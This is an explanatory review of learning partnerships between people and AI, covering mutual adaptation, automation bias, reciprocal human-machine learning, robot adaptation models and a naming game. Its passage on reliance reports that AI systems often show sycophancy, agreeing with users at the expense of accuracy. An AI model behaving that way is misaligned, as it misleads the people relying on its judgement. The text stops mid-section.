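# Learning partnerships between people and AI: mutual adaptation, over-reliance, and who decides what results mean

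## What it means for a person and a machine to share an understanding

In a learning partnership, a person and an AI system each change what they do in response to the other. The AI system is usually a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt. Researchers use these models to summarise papers, sort documents and look for themes in interviews, and some of that work ends in a decision about what the material means. Supporters of learning partnerships want the person and the model to build a common understanding of the material and keep revising it. Critics fear that the person will stop interpreting the material and adopt the model's reading.

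A person and a machine have a *shared understanding* when the categories, meanings and expectations they use in a joint task are similar enough for each to predict what the other will do. This definition concerns how well their choices align and doesn't require the machine to have human-like experiences or beliefs.

### Interpretation, measurement and checking

Suppose a researcher and a language model are coding 1,000 interview excerpts on why patients stop taking a medicine. They attach a short label, or code, to each excerpt so that the researcher can group and count similar passages. One patient says she stopped when the price changed again and nobody told her why. The model codes this as "cost", and the researcher codes it as "distrust". Her words support both codes, but the choice matters because many "cost" codes would suggest making the medicine cheaper, while many "distrust" codes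 would suggest having someone phone the patients.

*Interpretation* is deciding what such a remark means. Measurement is work such as counting how many excerpts mention a price, and checking is confirming that a quotation matches the transcript or that the totals add up. Both usually come with an *answer key*, an independent standard against which anyone can score the result. If two people count the word "price" in the same transcripts and get different numbers, at least one of them has made a mistake. There is no answer key for choosing between "cost" and "distrust". The researcher could write a rule that every mention of price counts as "cost", and a colleague could then check the labels against the rule, but whoever wrote the rule did the interpreting. *Interpretive authority* is the standing to decide which interpretation the study adopts and to answer for it afterwards.

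Research on human teams offers a more detailed account of what two parties might share. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of thinking about human-AI collaboration, describes four parts of a "shared mental model": the task and its procedures, the equipment and its limits, each member's knowledge and skills, and the rules for who does what and when to step in. The researcher and the model might follow the same coding procedure, and the researcher might know that the model relies on explicit words and have a settled rule for disagreements. They could match on all four parts and still differ over the patient, because none of the four settles whether "cost" covers a price change that nobody explained.

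### Who learns from whom

In the simplest arrangement, the machine learns from the person. The researcher corrects the model's labels, and its later labels become more like his. Tong describes a version called active learning, which requires less labeling because the model selects the hardest or most ambiguous items for the expert. The person can also learn from the machine. If the model keeps using the label "cost", the researcher may notice how often prices come up and revise his own codes, while the model stays the same.

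*Mutual adaptation* is the process in which the person and the machine both change. After discussing the patient's remark, they might settle on a code that neither began with, "unexplained price change", and both apply it to the remaining excerpts.

Researchers do not draw these distinctions consistently. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) found that papers used "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, and that "co" sometimes meant "collaborative" and sometimes "mutual". One definition they cite separates the terms. Partners first adapt their behaviour to the task and to each other (co-adaptation), then sustain what works by communicating about it, and co-learning is the alternation of these two stages. Kumar and colleagues classed 84% of the papers they examined as describing two-way adaptation and 6% as describing one-way adaptation.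 They had searched for papers on two-way adaptation, so these figures do not show how common it is among AI systems in general.

Many of the studies in their review also concern robots and physical or simulated tasks. One had 69 people carry a table with a robot, and several, with 10 to 37 participants each, used a simulated restaurant with a robot waiter. These experiments are good evidence that people and machines can adjust their behaviour to each other. They are weaker evidence about cases where the meaning of a remark is in question, because people can't check a meaning by looking, as they can check whether the table has arrived.

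### Three timescales of machine learning

A researcher who learns something on Monday normally still knows it on Tuesday, but whether a language model retains what it learned depends on which of three places the change occurred in.

Within a conversation, the model generates each reply from the text so far, which is held in its context window. If the researcher writes "when a patient complains that nobody explained a change, consider distrust", the next labels may well reflect the instruction. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) describes this as adapting a frozen model through the instructions, examples or evidence that accompany a query. The model is "frozen" because its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how strongly each unit of the network influences others, stay the same throughout the conversation. A new conversation starts without the instruction.

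Stored memory carries a correction across sessions. Software around the model saves notes in a file or database and later puts the relevant ones back into the context. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes one such cycle, in which the system retrieves a relevant skill from memory, carries out the task with the frozen model, and uses the feedback to rewrite the memory. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper by a vendor called The Memory Company, tested the idea on Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, using a memory that turned each episode into short rules in plain language. Success rates rose over repeated trials as the rules accumulated, while the same models without the memory stayed flat. This result comes from the vendor itself, and from tasks where somebody could say whether the attempt had succeeded. In the interview study, only the researcher judges what counts as "distrust", so a rising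 rate of agreement would show that the model had come to match him, but not that it coded the interviews better.

The researcher can read, edit and delete notes of this kind. However, *Decoupling Memory from Context* shows that if a system appends every lesson, the text that accompanies each query grows in proportion to the number of past cases, O(N). Fetching a bounded selection of notes keeps the length constant, O(1), but then a correction from excerpt 12 has no effect on excerpt 700 unless the system happens to fetch it.

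Retraining changes a model's weights, and it happens away from the user. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. They may then collect feedback and repeat the process with a new version. Praising a model in a chat doesn't change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, points out. The article gives two reasons for caution. Networks that take in new material tend to overwrite what they held before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and hostile users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback. The researcher's view of the price remark might therefore reach the weights months later, mixed with feedback from many strangers, or never. A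 new release halfway through the study could also change how the model codes, for reasons unrelated to him.

A deployed language model normally adapts within a conversation. It adapts across sessions if the product includes a memory, and it does not retrain itself on what its users tell it. "Continuous" or "continual" learning can refer to any of these processes. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines continual learning narrowly, as updating a model's weights from its experience in deployment. *Learning on the Job* uses the term for a system whose weights never change. Patel also presents the argument that this difference may stop mattering, because a model whose context window could hold six months of experience in a job would have little need to store that experience in its weights.

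*Learning, Fast and Slow* combines learning through the context with training the model's parameters. It treats the context as "fast" weights, which absorb the details of a task, and the parameters as "slow" weights, which stay closer to their original state. On reasoning tasks, the combination needed as few as a third as many examples as training the parameters alone, and it caused less forgetting. But this is a training method, and chatting with a finished model does not trigger it.

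Mutual adaptation is therefore lopsided. The researcher's habits change as he uses the model, whether or not he intends it, and he carries them into his next project. The model's adaptations last only as long as someone has arranged for them to last. When the two appear to be converging, the researcher may be the only one adapting.

### Reliance and automation bias

*Reliance* is acting on a machine's output. *Over-reliance* is accepting the output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search and checking. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, adds that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the machine. It cites evidence of the bias from aviation, medical diagnosis and an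 experiment on labelling data, a task close to interview coding.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when the model codes "side effects" for a patient who mentioned none and the researcher lets the label stand. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. If the researcher asked the model to pull out every excerpt about side effects and read only those, they would miss a patient who described feeling unsteady on the stairs without calling it a side effect. Omissions are harder to catch, because a wrong label is still on the page, where a second reader might question it.

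Calling someone over-reliant or under-reliant assumes that there is a right answer. Suppose the researcher changes his label from "distrust" to the model's label, "cost". He may have deferred to the model, or he may have gone back to the transcript and found that the patient talked about money for ten minutes. The final label is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether he learned something.

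The same ambiguity affects the model. If the researcher objects and the model switches to "distrust", it may be responding to the reason he gave or only to the fact that he objected. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI systems often show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreement is therefore poor evidence of a shared understanding. A better test, which follows from the definition, is to give both sides excerpts they have never discussed and see whether each can predict the other's label and the reasons for it.

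### Licklider's proposal

The idea of a partnership between person and computer is much older than language models. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, borrowed a term from biology, where symbiosis means two unlike organisms living in close dependence, as a fig tree does with the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would turn hypotheses into testable models, run them against data, plot the graphs and do the rest of the routine work that prepares for a decision. He based this division on a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957, which showed that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one instance he spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then found what he needed to know in a few seconds. He admitted that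 this sample of one was inadequate. Tong calls the resulting vision a "co-equal" partnership, but Licklider expected the machine to do only some diagnosis and pattern-matching, with "a clearly secondary status in those areas". He also did not expect the arrangement to be permanent. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only a brain could do, and guessed that the period of partnership might last 15 years, or 10, or 500.

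### Where the views divide

Licklider's division of labour works if routine preparation can be cleanly separated from evaluation. The remark about the price calls for evaluation in the middle of coding 1,000 excerpts, a task that looks like preparation. Supporters of learning partnerships, some of whom have proposed frameworks for reciprocal learning, would have the researcher and the model each give reasons and revise their codes. Other researchers study whether a common vocabulary could form through repeated exchanges with neither side in charge. Some people would give the decision to whichever side has been more reliable on similar excerpts. Others would leave it with the researcher regardless of the model's record, because somebody has to answer for the study's claims.

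Part of this disagreement is about responsibility, which no experiment will settle, but much of the rest is about facts. Giving authority to the more reliable side makes sense only where reliability can be measured, and its appeal depends on whether people and machines together do better than the better of the two alone. The hope for partnership depends on whether repeated adaptation corrects errors or entrenches them. Leaving the final decision to people protects little if they stop judging for themselves once they have seen the machine's interpretation, or if they lose the skills needed to check it. If either happens, it also matters which working arrangements can keep a person's judgement independent.

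## The case for people and machines as learning partners

Many organisations keep a *human in the loop* of an automated task to label examples for the machine, approve its output or correct its mistakes. Supporters of learning partnerships agree that the person is needed, but object that the person's corrections improve the machine while the person may learn little. They would redesign the work so that both learn from it.

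A program trained to recognise criminal messages on last year's forums becomes less accurate as slang and schemes change, unless somebody notices. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni, Zagalsky and colleagues, 2023) argues that continual human involvement can limit both this decline and the machine's biases, while people go on learning from what the machine finds. The interview study could have the same problem. If the clinics raised their prices after the 400th interview, later remarks about price might mean something different from earlier ones, but a code settled in the first week would still reflect the old meaning.

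Each side also notices things the other misses. Zagalsky, Te'Eni and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that human experts can't keep up with the volume and speed of the messages that need classifying, while machine-learning methods often lack the context to decide correctly and can't explain their decisions. A model could go through all 1,000 interview excerpts in an afternoon and find that complaints about price cluster in one clinic. The researcher may know that this clinic sent its patients a confusing letter in March. The researcher needs both facts to refine "cost" into "unexplained price change".

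The last part of the argument is about the person who only labels. Fruchter (2025), in *Optimizing Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that when machines keep learning and their human experts don't, the gap in knowledge widens until the experts can no longer meaningfully oversee the machines. Deployed language models don't normally retrain themselves on what users tell them, so this gap would widen with each new release, not with each conversation. Even at that slower pace, an expert who approved labels for five years without learning anything could end up supervising a system he no longer understood.

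### One cycle of reciprocal learning

Researchers at Bar-Ilan University and Tel Aviv University have turned this argument into a method called Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning (RHML). Their position paper, *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)* (Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav, 2023), bases the method on two accounts of how people learn in pairs: Jörg's theory of reciprocal learning, and Havruta, the Jewish tradition in which two partners study a text together and question each other's readings. The paper offers the comparison as a reason to build such systems but doesn't test it. The comparison also sets a high standard, since a good Havruta partner defends a reading until he hears a reason to give it up, while a sycophantic model may drop it as soon as someone objects.

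Te'eni and colleagues developed the idea for sorting text messages into categories. A human expert and a model repeatedly exchange feedback about the classification, and each then adjusts its *knowledge representation*, the form in which it stores information about the categories. The model's representation is whatever it has stored from training to tell one category from another. The expert's is a set of concepts, which researchers can record by having the expert draw a concept map, a diagram of ideas and the links between them. A program called Fusion supports the exchange.

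Suppose an expert and a model are trying to identify professional hackers on a forum, and one post offers a tool "tested on two banks". The expert labels the author a professional, because testing before selling suggests discipline. The model labels the author an amateur, because the post resembles many earlier ones by amateurs. The expert gives the model his label and perhaps the words that led him to it, and the model shows him its conflicting label and some similar posts. He may decide that the model is wrong, keep his label and add "tests before selling" to his concept map. Or he may find that amateurs often boast about tests, and stop treating testing as a sign of a professional. The model then updates on the label he settles on, and the next batch begins.

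An ordinary human-in-the-loop system would have kept only that final label. In RHML, the change in the expert's concepts is also a result, because he will apply the changed concepts to posts the model hasn't flagged.

The order of the two labels matters. If the expert sees the model's label, "amateur", before he has formed a view and lets it stand, the model is trained on its own label and neither learns anything from the cycle. *A Hybrid Mixed Methods Design of Qualitative Enhancement and Reciprocal Feedback Loop* (Silverman, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that puts qualitative work before the automated classification, so that people can make sense of the material first.

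The person and the machine learn from each other without having equal authority. In *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning (RHML)*, Bar-Ilan University's description of the programme, the expert stays in the loop to oversee and improve the model, and keeps learning while doing so. RHML therefore allows a person to make the final decision, but requires that person to keep learning.

### What the message studies found

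Zagalsky and colleagues tried an early version of Fusion in two case studies of classifying text from the cyber domain. The experts clearly improved the model's classification over time, and both sides developed their knowledge of the categories. The paper leaves open the problem of how to capture and represent knowledge that the person and the machine have gained jointly. A concept map holds the expert's part of that knowledge and the trained model holds the rest, and neither party can directly read what the other has stored.

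Te'eni and colleagues developed Fusion further on two kinds of cybersecurity forum, one about drug trafficking and the other about hacker attacks. They then ran two experiments that tracked learning in both the people and the machine over eight cycles. Unlike a before-and-after comparison, eight cycles are enough to tell a lasting trend from a single good round.

*Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of change on the human side. Two cybersecurity experts worked with RHML software to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum. Detection became more accurate over time, and the experts' concept maps improved. The maps came to describe the threat in terms of a hacker's capabilities, intent and behaviour, which the experts needed to tell professionals from amateurs. Bar-Ilan University also lists an earlier paper,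 by Lewinsky, Te'eni and colleagues (2024), that used the approach to detect terrorist influencers on the darknet, the part of the internet reachable only with special software.

These results support the claim that people can keep learning while they train a machine, but they are weaker evidence that the machine caused that learning. Two experts who read thousands of hackers' messages would probably draw better maps afterward than before, even without the software. To isolate the machine's contribution, researchers would have to give the same messages to similar experts without the software and compare the maps. With only two participants, it is also hard to know whether other experts would have learned as much.

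Accuracy is also a less stable measure here than it sounds. Who counts as a professional hacker depends partly on the definition, and the experts were refining theirs as they went. If the model is scored against the experts' own labels, the correct answers change whenever their concepts do. A model that scores 80% in the first cycle and 90% in the eighth may have become better at spotting the same people, or the experts may have moved towards a definition that is easier for a model to apply. Forum messages at least allow an outside check in principle, since some hackers eventually carry out attacks, but no later event will show whether the patient meant "cost" or "distrust".

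### Dividing the work when both sides learn

Te'eni (2025), in *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration*, argues that performance, the usual basis for dividing tasks between people and intelligent machines, can no longer be the only criterion because the two learn differently. He proposes first deciding how much autonomy the machine should have, then delegating tasks dynamically.

Suppose the model agrees with a panel of experienced coders on 92% of routine excerpts and the researcher agrees with the panel on 88%. A rule that assigns work by performance gives the model every routine excerpt and leaves the researcher only the hard cases. After a few months, he no longer has a clear sense of what an ordinary remark about price sounds like, which he needs to recognise an unusual one. Under Te'eni's approach, he could keep a share of the routine work because of what it teaches him, and accept a few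 more errors now.

Someone has to decide how many errors to accept in exchange for that teaching. Fruchter treats this as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics that finds the best way to steer a changing quantity over time. The quantity here is the accuracy of decisions, which changes with the effort that the person and the machine put into learning independently and from each other. Effort produces knowledge, which improves accuracy by an amount that depends on how complex the knowledge is, how well it can be explained and how fast it decays. The best plan yields the most accuracy after subtracting a penalty for the effort.

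Fruchter gives two solutions to the problem. The open-loop solution fixes the whole learning schedule at the start, while the feedback solution sets the effort at each moment based on the system's current accuracy. The model also gives optimal stopping times, after which further learning is not worth the effort.

Fruchter's argument for the model starts from the worry that people who stop learning will be excluded from oversight, but the model's stopping times fit poorly with that worry. The model maximises a quantity that contains only accuracy and cost, so an expert's learning counts only to the extent that it makes decisions more accurate. Once it no longer does, the optimal plan is to stop, even if the expert can then no longer tell when the machine has gone wrong. Te'eni's point applies here too. If human oversight has value beyond its effect on today's accuracy, the calculation has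 to include that value explicitly, and somebody has to choose its size.

### A robot that decides whether to insist

The most precise model of mutual adaptation comes from robotics, where a person and a robot move the same object and any disagreement is easy to see. Suppose they are carrying a table out of a room and can turn it so that the robot either faces the door or has its back to it. The robot's designers rate the first option as better because it gives the robot a clearer view of the door, but the person may prefer the second. If the two keep turning the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move. If the robot always gives way, they settle for the worse option. If it never gives way, the person may lose trust in it and stop using it.

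*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposed the bounded-memory adaptation model for situations like this. In the model, the person follows one of several strategies and sometimes switches between them. Her *adaptability*, α, measures her inclination to adapt to the robot. In the simplest version, it is the probability that she switches to the robot's strategy when the two disagree.

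*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) models people as having "bounded memory", meaning that a person responds only to her last *k* interactions with the robot. The paper traces this simplification to Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. The limit keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

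The robot can see the table but not α. It keeps a *belief* about α, which in this field means a probability for each value that α might have, and it revises those probabilities after each thing the person does. Say that α is either 0.1, for someone who rarely switches, or 0.9, for someone who nearly always does, and that the robot starts by giving each value a probability of 50%. The robot turns the table its own way, and the person goes along with it. An adaptable person would do this 90% of the time and a stubborn one 10% of the time, so Bayes' rule gives

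P(α = 0.9 | she switched) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

After she switched once, the robot's estimate of the probability that she is adaptable rose from 50% to 90%. If she had refused, the same calculation would have lowered it to 10%. A switch followed by a refusal would bring it back to 50%.

The robot then uses this belief to choose its next move. Before the first disagreement, its estimate of the probability that she will switch is 0.5. After one refusal, the estimate falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Suppose leaving the room the better way earns 10 points, leaving the other way earns 7, and each turn spent pulling against each other loses 1 point. At the start, insisting for one turn and then giving way if she refuses earns an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 7.5 points. Giving way at once earns 7, so the robot insists. After a refusal, insisting again would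 earn an average of 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 7 − 1 = 6.54 points, which is less than 7, so the robot gives way.

The real calculation covers many future turns and many more situations than this one. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) notes that it can't be solved exactly in practice and uses an approximate method that can handle hundreds of thousands of states.

### Who steers whom

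Experiments with people suggest that this works. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) reports that teams using the model performed better than teams in which only the robot adapted, and that people continued to trust the robot. In the 2016 work, people also found the adaptive robot more trustworthy than one that followed the best strategy regardless of how adaptable they were. The p-value for that comparison was 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the result is weak evidence on its own. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same advantage over one-way adaptation in three settings: handling objects together, moving past each other in a shared space, and *shared autonomy*, in which a person operates a robot that also contributes movements of its own.

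*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* also explains that the advantage arose because a large number of users adapted to the robot. These users gave up their own strategy for the robot's. The robot adapted too, by revising its estimate of each user and sometimes giving way, but it always ranked the strategies the same way because its designers had fixed the points for each in advance. In practice, the robot steers users who are willing to change strategy and goes along with the rest.

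This is reasonable for moving a table, since facing the door does help and a person who tries it can find that out for herself. It would be a poor model for interpretation. Software built on the same principle might rate "cost" as the better code for remarks about price. If the researcher accepted "cost" once, the software would become more confident that he would accept it again, and would press the label on him more often. His agreement would be evidence that he is adaptable but not that "cost" is right, because α measures how readily he switches, regardless of whether he has good reason to. The model also needs a settled ranking of the outcomes before it starts, and in the interview study the two parties disagree about that ranking. Other researchers have tried to do without one, as in the Metropolis-Hastings naming game, where neither party's label starts with priority over the other's.

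When a robot turns a table, it also gives its partner an instruction without a reason. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes this as guiding the person "via disagreement through actions", and extends the model so that the robot can also speak. Talking could matter because partners often adapt without being aware of it. *Becoming Team Members*, a study of how people and robots learn to work together, reports this and adds that the new behaviour acquires a meaning for them only when they discuss it. A person who has adapted without discussing it may face the robot towards the door every time without knowing why, and so have no way to recognise when the other direction would be better.

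Definitions in the field don't always require the parties to influence each other. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as a process in which at least two parties concurrently change their behaviour or mental models because of changes in the task or team situation. Two colleagues who each put on a coat because the heating has failed would come close to meeting this definition, even if neither influenced the other. The case for partnership needs a stronger definition that requires one side to change because of what the other did.

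### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can change how they act around a machine without understanding anything new, as some of the table carriers may have. Chess offers better evidence that people can learn new ideas from a machine. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained through play against itself, without human games. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns linked to its choice of moves. They kept those that seemed new compared with human play and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples, reasoning that an idea that can't be taught to another network is unlikely to be teachable to a person.

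Four top grandmasters then each tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated these ideas. They next studied AlphaZero's own moves in such positions, then tried new positions that called for the same ideas. All four did better than they had at the start, and because these positions were new, they couldn't have succeeded by memorising the answers.

Four players is a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice with an odd type of puzzle. The scoring also counted AlphaZero's move as correct, so a player's score rose when he agreed with the machine more often. In chess, agreement is a fair proxy for skill, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and anyone who doubts one of its moves can play the position out. If a researcher agreed more often with a language model about what patients mean, the same kind of score would rise, but that would not be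 evidence that he had learned anything about patients.

The AlphaZero experiment shows that people can learn from a machine, but AlphaZero did not learn from the grandmasters. The forum studies show that experts can improve a machine. Neither finding alone shows that the two kinds of learning build on each other the way supporters of partnership expect.

### Frameworks for adapting in both directions

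Some researchers have tried to make two-way adaptation a general aim for AI. *Alignment* usually means getting an AI system to act according to human intentions and values. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and argued that the word should also cover how people adjust to AI by learning to understand it, criticise it and work with it. This broader definition makes human adjustment a subject for research, where it had often been treated as a matter of user training.

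This also makes it urgent to say what people should adjust. Suppose a researcher learns that the model relies on explicit words, so he rereads every excerpt in which a patient hints at something. That adjustment makes him a better critic of the model. Another researcher might instead adjust by starting to think of patients' complaints in whatever terms the model handles well. A literature review can describe the two directions, but it can't show that pursuing both together produces more of the first kind of adjustment than the second.

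*The Human-AI Handshake Framework* (Pyae, 2025) lists five features that a two-way collaboration should have: information exchange, mutual learning, validation, feedback, and each side extending the other's capabilities. Validation is a useful addition because two parties can exchange feedback for months without either checking whether the other is right. The paper gives ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot as examples of tools that reflect the framework. Both adapt to their users, but this learning is shallow compared with the person's. It is a reasonable hypothesis that a partnership with all five features would outperform one with only some of them, but the paper does not test it.

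Testing such claims first requires showing that the two sides influenced each other. Çögenli (2026), in *Socioduality*, proposes a sequence of three moves as the minimum standard. For example, the researcher might write that the price remark is about distrust, because nobody explained the change. The model might reply that 40 other excerpts mention an unexplained change and only some of them sound distrustful. The researcher might then split the code in two. This counts as an episode only if the record contains evidence that the model's reply responded to what the researcher wrote and that the reply then influenced his next move. If he had simply written "next excerpt", it would be unclear from the record whether he had considered the reply, and Çögenli's scheme would classify the case as "indeterminate".

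Çögenli tried the scheme on three real records of people talking to AI systems, with language models doing the coding in two separate series. The remaining disagreements were mostly about whether a reply had really shaped the next move, the question that matters most for a learning partnership. Another analysis added three records. These six model-coded conversations show that the scheme can be used, but they are far too few to establish how often people and machines influence each other in ordinary work.

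Even a clear episode doesn't show that anybody learned. Çögenli counts an exchange as an episode if the person considers the reply and keeps his view, and notes that repeated exchanges can lead to agreement, divergence, stagnation or escalation. To test for learning, one would have to give the researcher new excerpts a week later, without the model, and see whether he still separates "unexplained price change" from "distrust" and can say why.

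## How a shared vocabulary can form when neither side has authority

In most learning partnerships described so far, someone decides in advance what counts as right. An expert supplies the final label, or a robot's designers rank its strategies before it meets anyone. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an arrangement with no such authority. In *co-creative learning*, a person and a machine each observe part of the same thing, exchange names for it, and gradually form a vocabulary that neither had at the start. The paper gives a mathematical account of why this should work and reports an experiment that tests it. The researchers revised the paper in October 2026 and withdrew one of its main claims.

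### Pooling what each side can observe

Suppose the researcher in the interview study has listened to the recordings, while the model has only the transcripts. He knows one patient laughed bitterly when she mentioned the price. The model can't hear the laugh, but it can compare her words with those in all the other excerpts.

If the model learns to copy his labels, it can only be as good as his view of the material. Okumura and colleagues write this target as p(s | x_human), the probability of each *sign* s (any name or label) given what the person observed. If the model instead sorts the excerpts alone, its target is p(s | x_AI), which leaves out the laugh. Co-creative learning aims at p(s | x_human, x_AI), the probability of each sign given both sets of observations. This is the *joint posterior*, where *posterior* means a probability that takes the evidence into account.

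Okumura and colleagues assume that the person and the machine can't share everything they have observed. If they could, calculating the joint posterior would be ordinary statistics. The machine has no access to the person's perceptions, and the person can make little sense of the machine's internal numbers, even printed out, so each side can convey what it knows only through the names.

### One round of the naming game

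*Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules of a naming game for two machines. Both players observe the same object, and each privately sorts it into a category. One round then goes as follows.

1. The speaker proposes a sign, choosing at random in proportion to how probable each sign is on its own evidence. A speaker that considers "A" 80% likely proposes it about 80% of the time.
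2. The listener compares the proposed sign with the one it currently uses for the object, and accepts or rejects the proposal.
3. The listener updates what it associates with each sign, and may re-sort the object.
4. The players swap roles.

Nobody tells either player whether a name was right. The listener accepts with probability

r = min(1, P(c | proposed sign) / P(c | current sign)).

Here *c* is the category the listener has put the object in, and P(c | sign) is the probability that an object with that sign belongs to *c*, given what the listener has learned so far.

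Suppose the listener currently calls an object "B", and the object's category has a probability of 0.6 among objects called "B". The speaker proposes "A", and the category's probability among objects called "A" is 0.3. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, so the listener accepts half the time. If the listener instead uses "A" and the speaker proposes "B", the ratio is 2, which the formula caps at 1, so the listener always accepts.

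The listener accepts any name that fits its own evidence at least as well as the current one. It also sometimes accepts a name that fits worse, because the speaker may have observed something the listener can't. If the listener always rejected such names, the speaker's evidence could never outweigh its own.

### Why the listener needs only its own evidence

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm proposes moves from one candidate to another and accepts or rejects each move so that, over a long run, it spends time on each candidate in proportion to its probability.

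Write S for the speaker's probability for a sign and L for the listener's P(c | sign). The joint probability of a sign is proportional to S × L. To decide on a move from "B" to "A", the algorithm multiplies the joint probability of "A" by the chance of proposing the opposite move, and divides by the same product for "B". The speaker's proposals follow S, so the ratio is

[S(A) × L(A) × S(B)] / [S(B) × L(B) × S(A)] = L(A) / L(B).

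The speaker's numbers cancel, leaving the ratio in the listener's rule. The speaker's evidence already affects how often it proposes each name, and the listener's evidence affects how often it accepts.

Continuing the earlier example, suppose the speaker considers "A" 80% likely and "B" 20% likely. Someone who could see both sides' evidence would multiply these by the listener's values of 0.3 for "A" and 0.6 for "B", and get 0.24 against 0.12. "A" is twice as probable, so its joint probability is two thirds. In the game, a listener using "A" hears "B" proposed in 20% of rounds and always accepts, so it switches to "B" 20% of the time. A listener using "B" hears "A" proposed in 80% of rounds and accepts half the time, so it switches to "A" 40% of the time. Because the listener leaves "B" twice as often as it leaves "A", it ends up using "A" two thirds of the time, which matches the joint probability.

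A listener that accepted everything would use "A" 80% of the time, reproducing only the speaker's view. If it relied only on its own evidence and had no prior preference between the names, it would favour "B" by two to one.

Taniguchi and colleagues proved the general result and pointed out that it holds even if one player always speaks and the other always listens. But the proof assumes that the speaker proposes signs in proportion to their probability and that the listener applies the formula exactly, and it describes what the game tends toward over a long run.

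Neither player has authority under this rule, but the more certain player has more influence. If a listener's probabilities were 0.99 for its current sign and 0.01 for the proposed one, it would accept about one such proposal in a hundred. Its names would usually prevail even if it had no good reason to be certain, and the pair could settle on a shared error.

### Collective predictive coding

Taniguchi and colleagues saw the game as a possible explanation of language. *Predictive coding* is a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and revises its picture of the world when those predictions fail. Under the *collective predictive coding* hypothesis, which extends this theory to groups, a community jointly works out the symbols that best help its members predict what they will each observe.

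*Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of several people looking at one apple. They agree on the word "apple", each uses it to predict their own observations, and the word connects their different views into a collective description. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) states the hypothesis more formally, proposing that the emergence of language can be modelled as Bayesian inference spread over many agents. The two-person game would then be a small-scale version of what speakers of a language do. In *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023), Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues extended the game to any number of artificial agents, using further approximations to keep the calculation manageable.

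The theory also supplies the formal definition of co-creative learning. Okumura and colleagues define a quantity called *collective free energy*:

F = −log p(X_AI, X_human) + KL(q ‖ p).

The first term depends on how well the overall model accounts for the observations. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the pair's combined beliefs, *q*, are from the joint posterior, *p*. Learning counts as co-creative if F is not expected to rise from one exchange to the next. If the observations and the model stay fixed, this means the pair's beliefs should not, on average, move further from the joint posterior.

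This tests whether two parties are pooling their information. It can't establish that human languages developed this way, and it gives no special weight to a person's belief.

### People and a machine sort circles

Okumura and colleagues tested the game with 90 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and analysed the results of 69. They excluded people who were inactive or seemed not to have followed the instructions, for instance because they never changed a classification. This could also exclude someone who considered every proposal and found no reason to change, so the remaining participants may have been more willing to adapt than the full group recruited.

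Each participant worked with a small statistical model, much simpler than a language model, to sort ten circles with notches cut into them. The circles came from three overlapping groups that differed in lightness, colour, size and the angle of the notch. The person saw the circles in grey, so they knew the lightness, size and notch angle. The model received numbers for lightness and colour. Neither had enough information to work out the groups alone, and participants were told that the model had different information from theirs.

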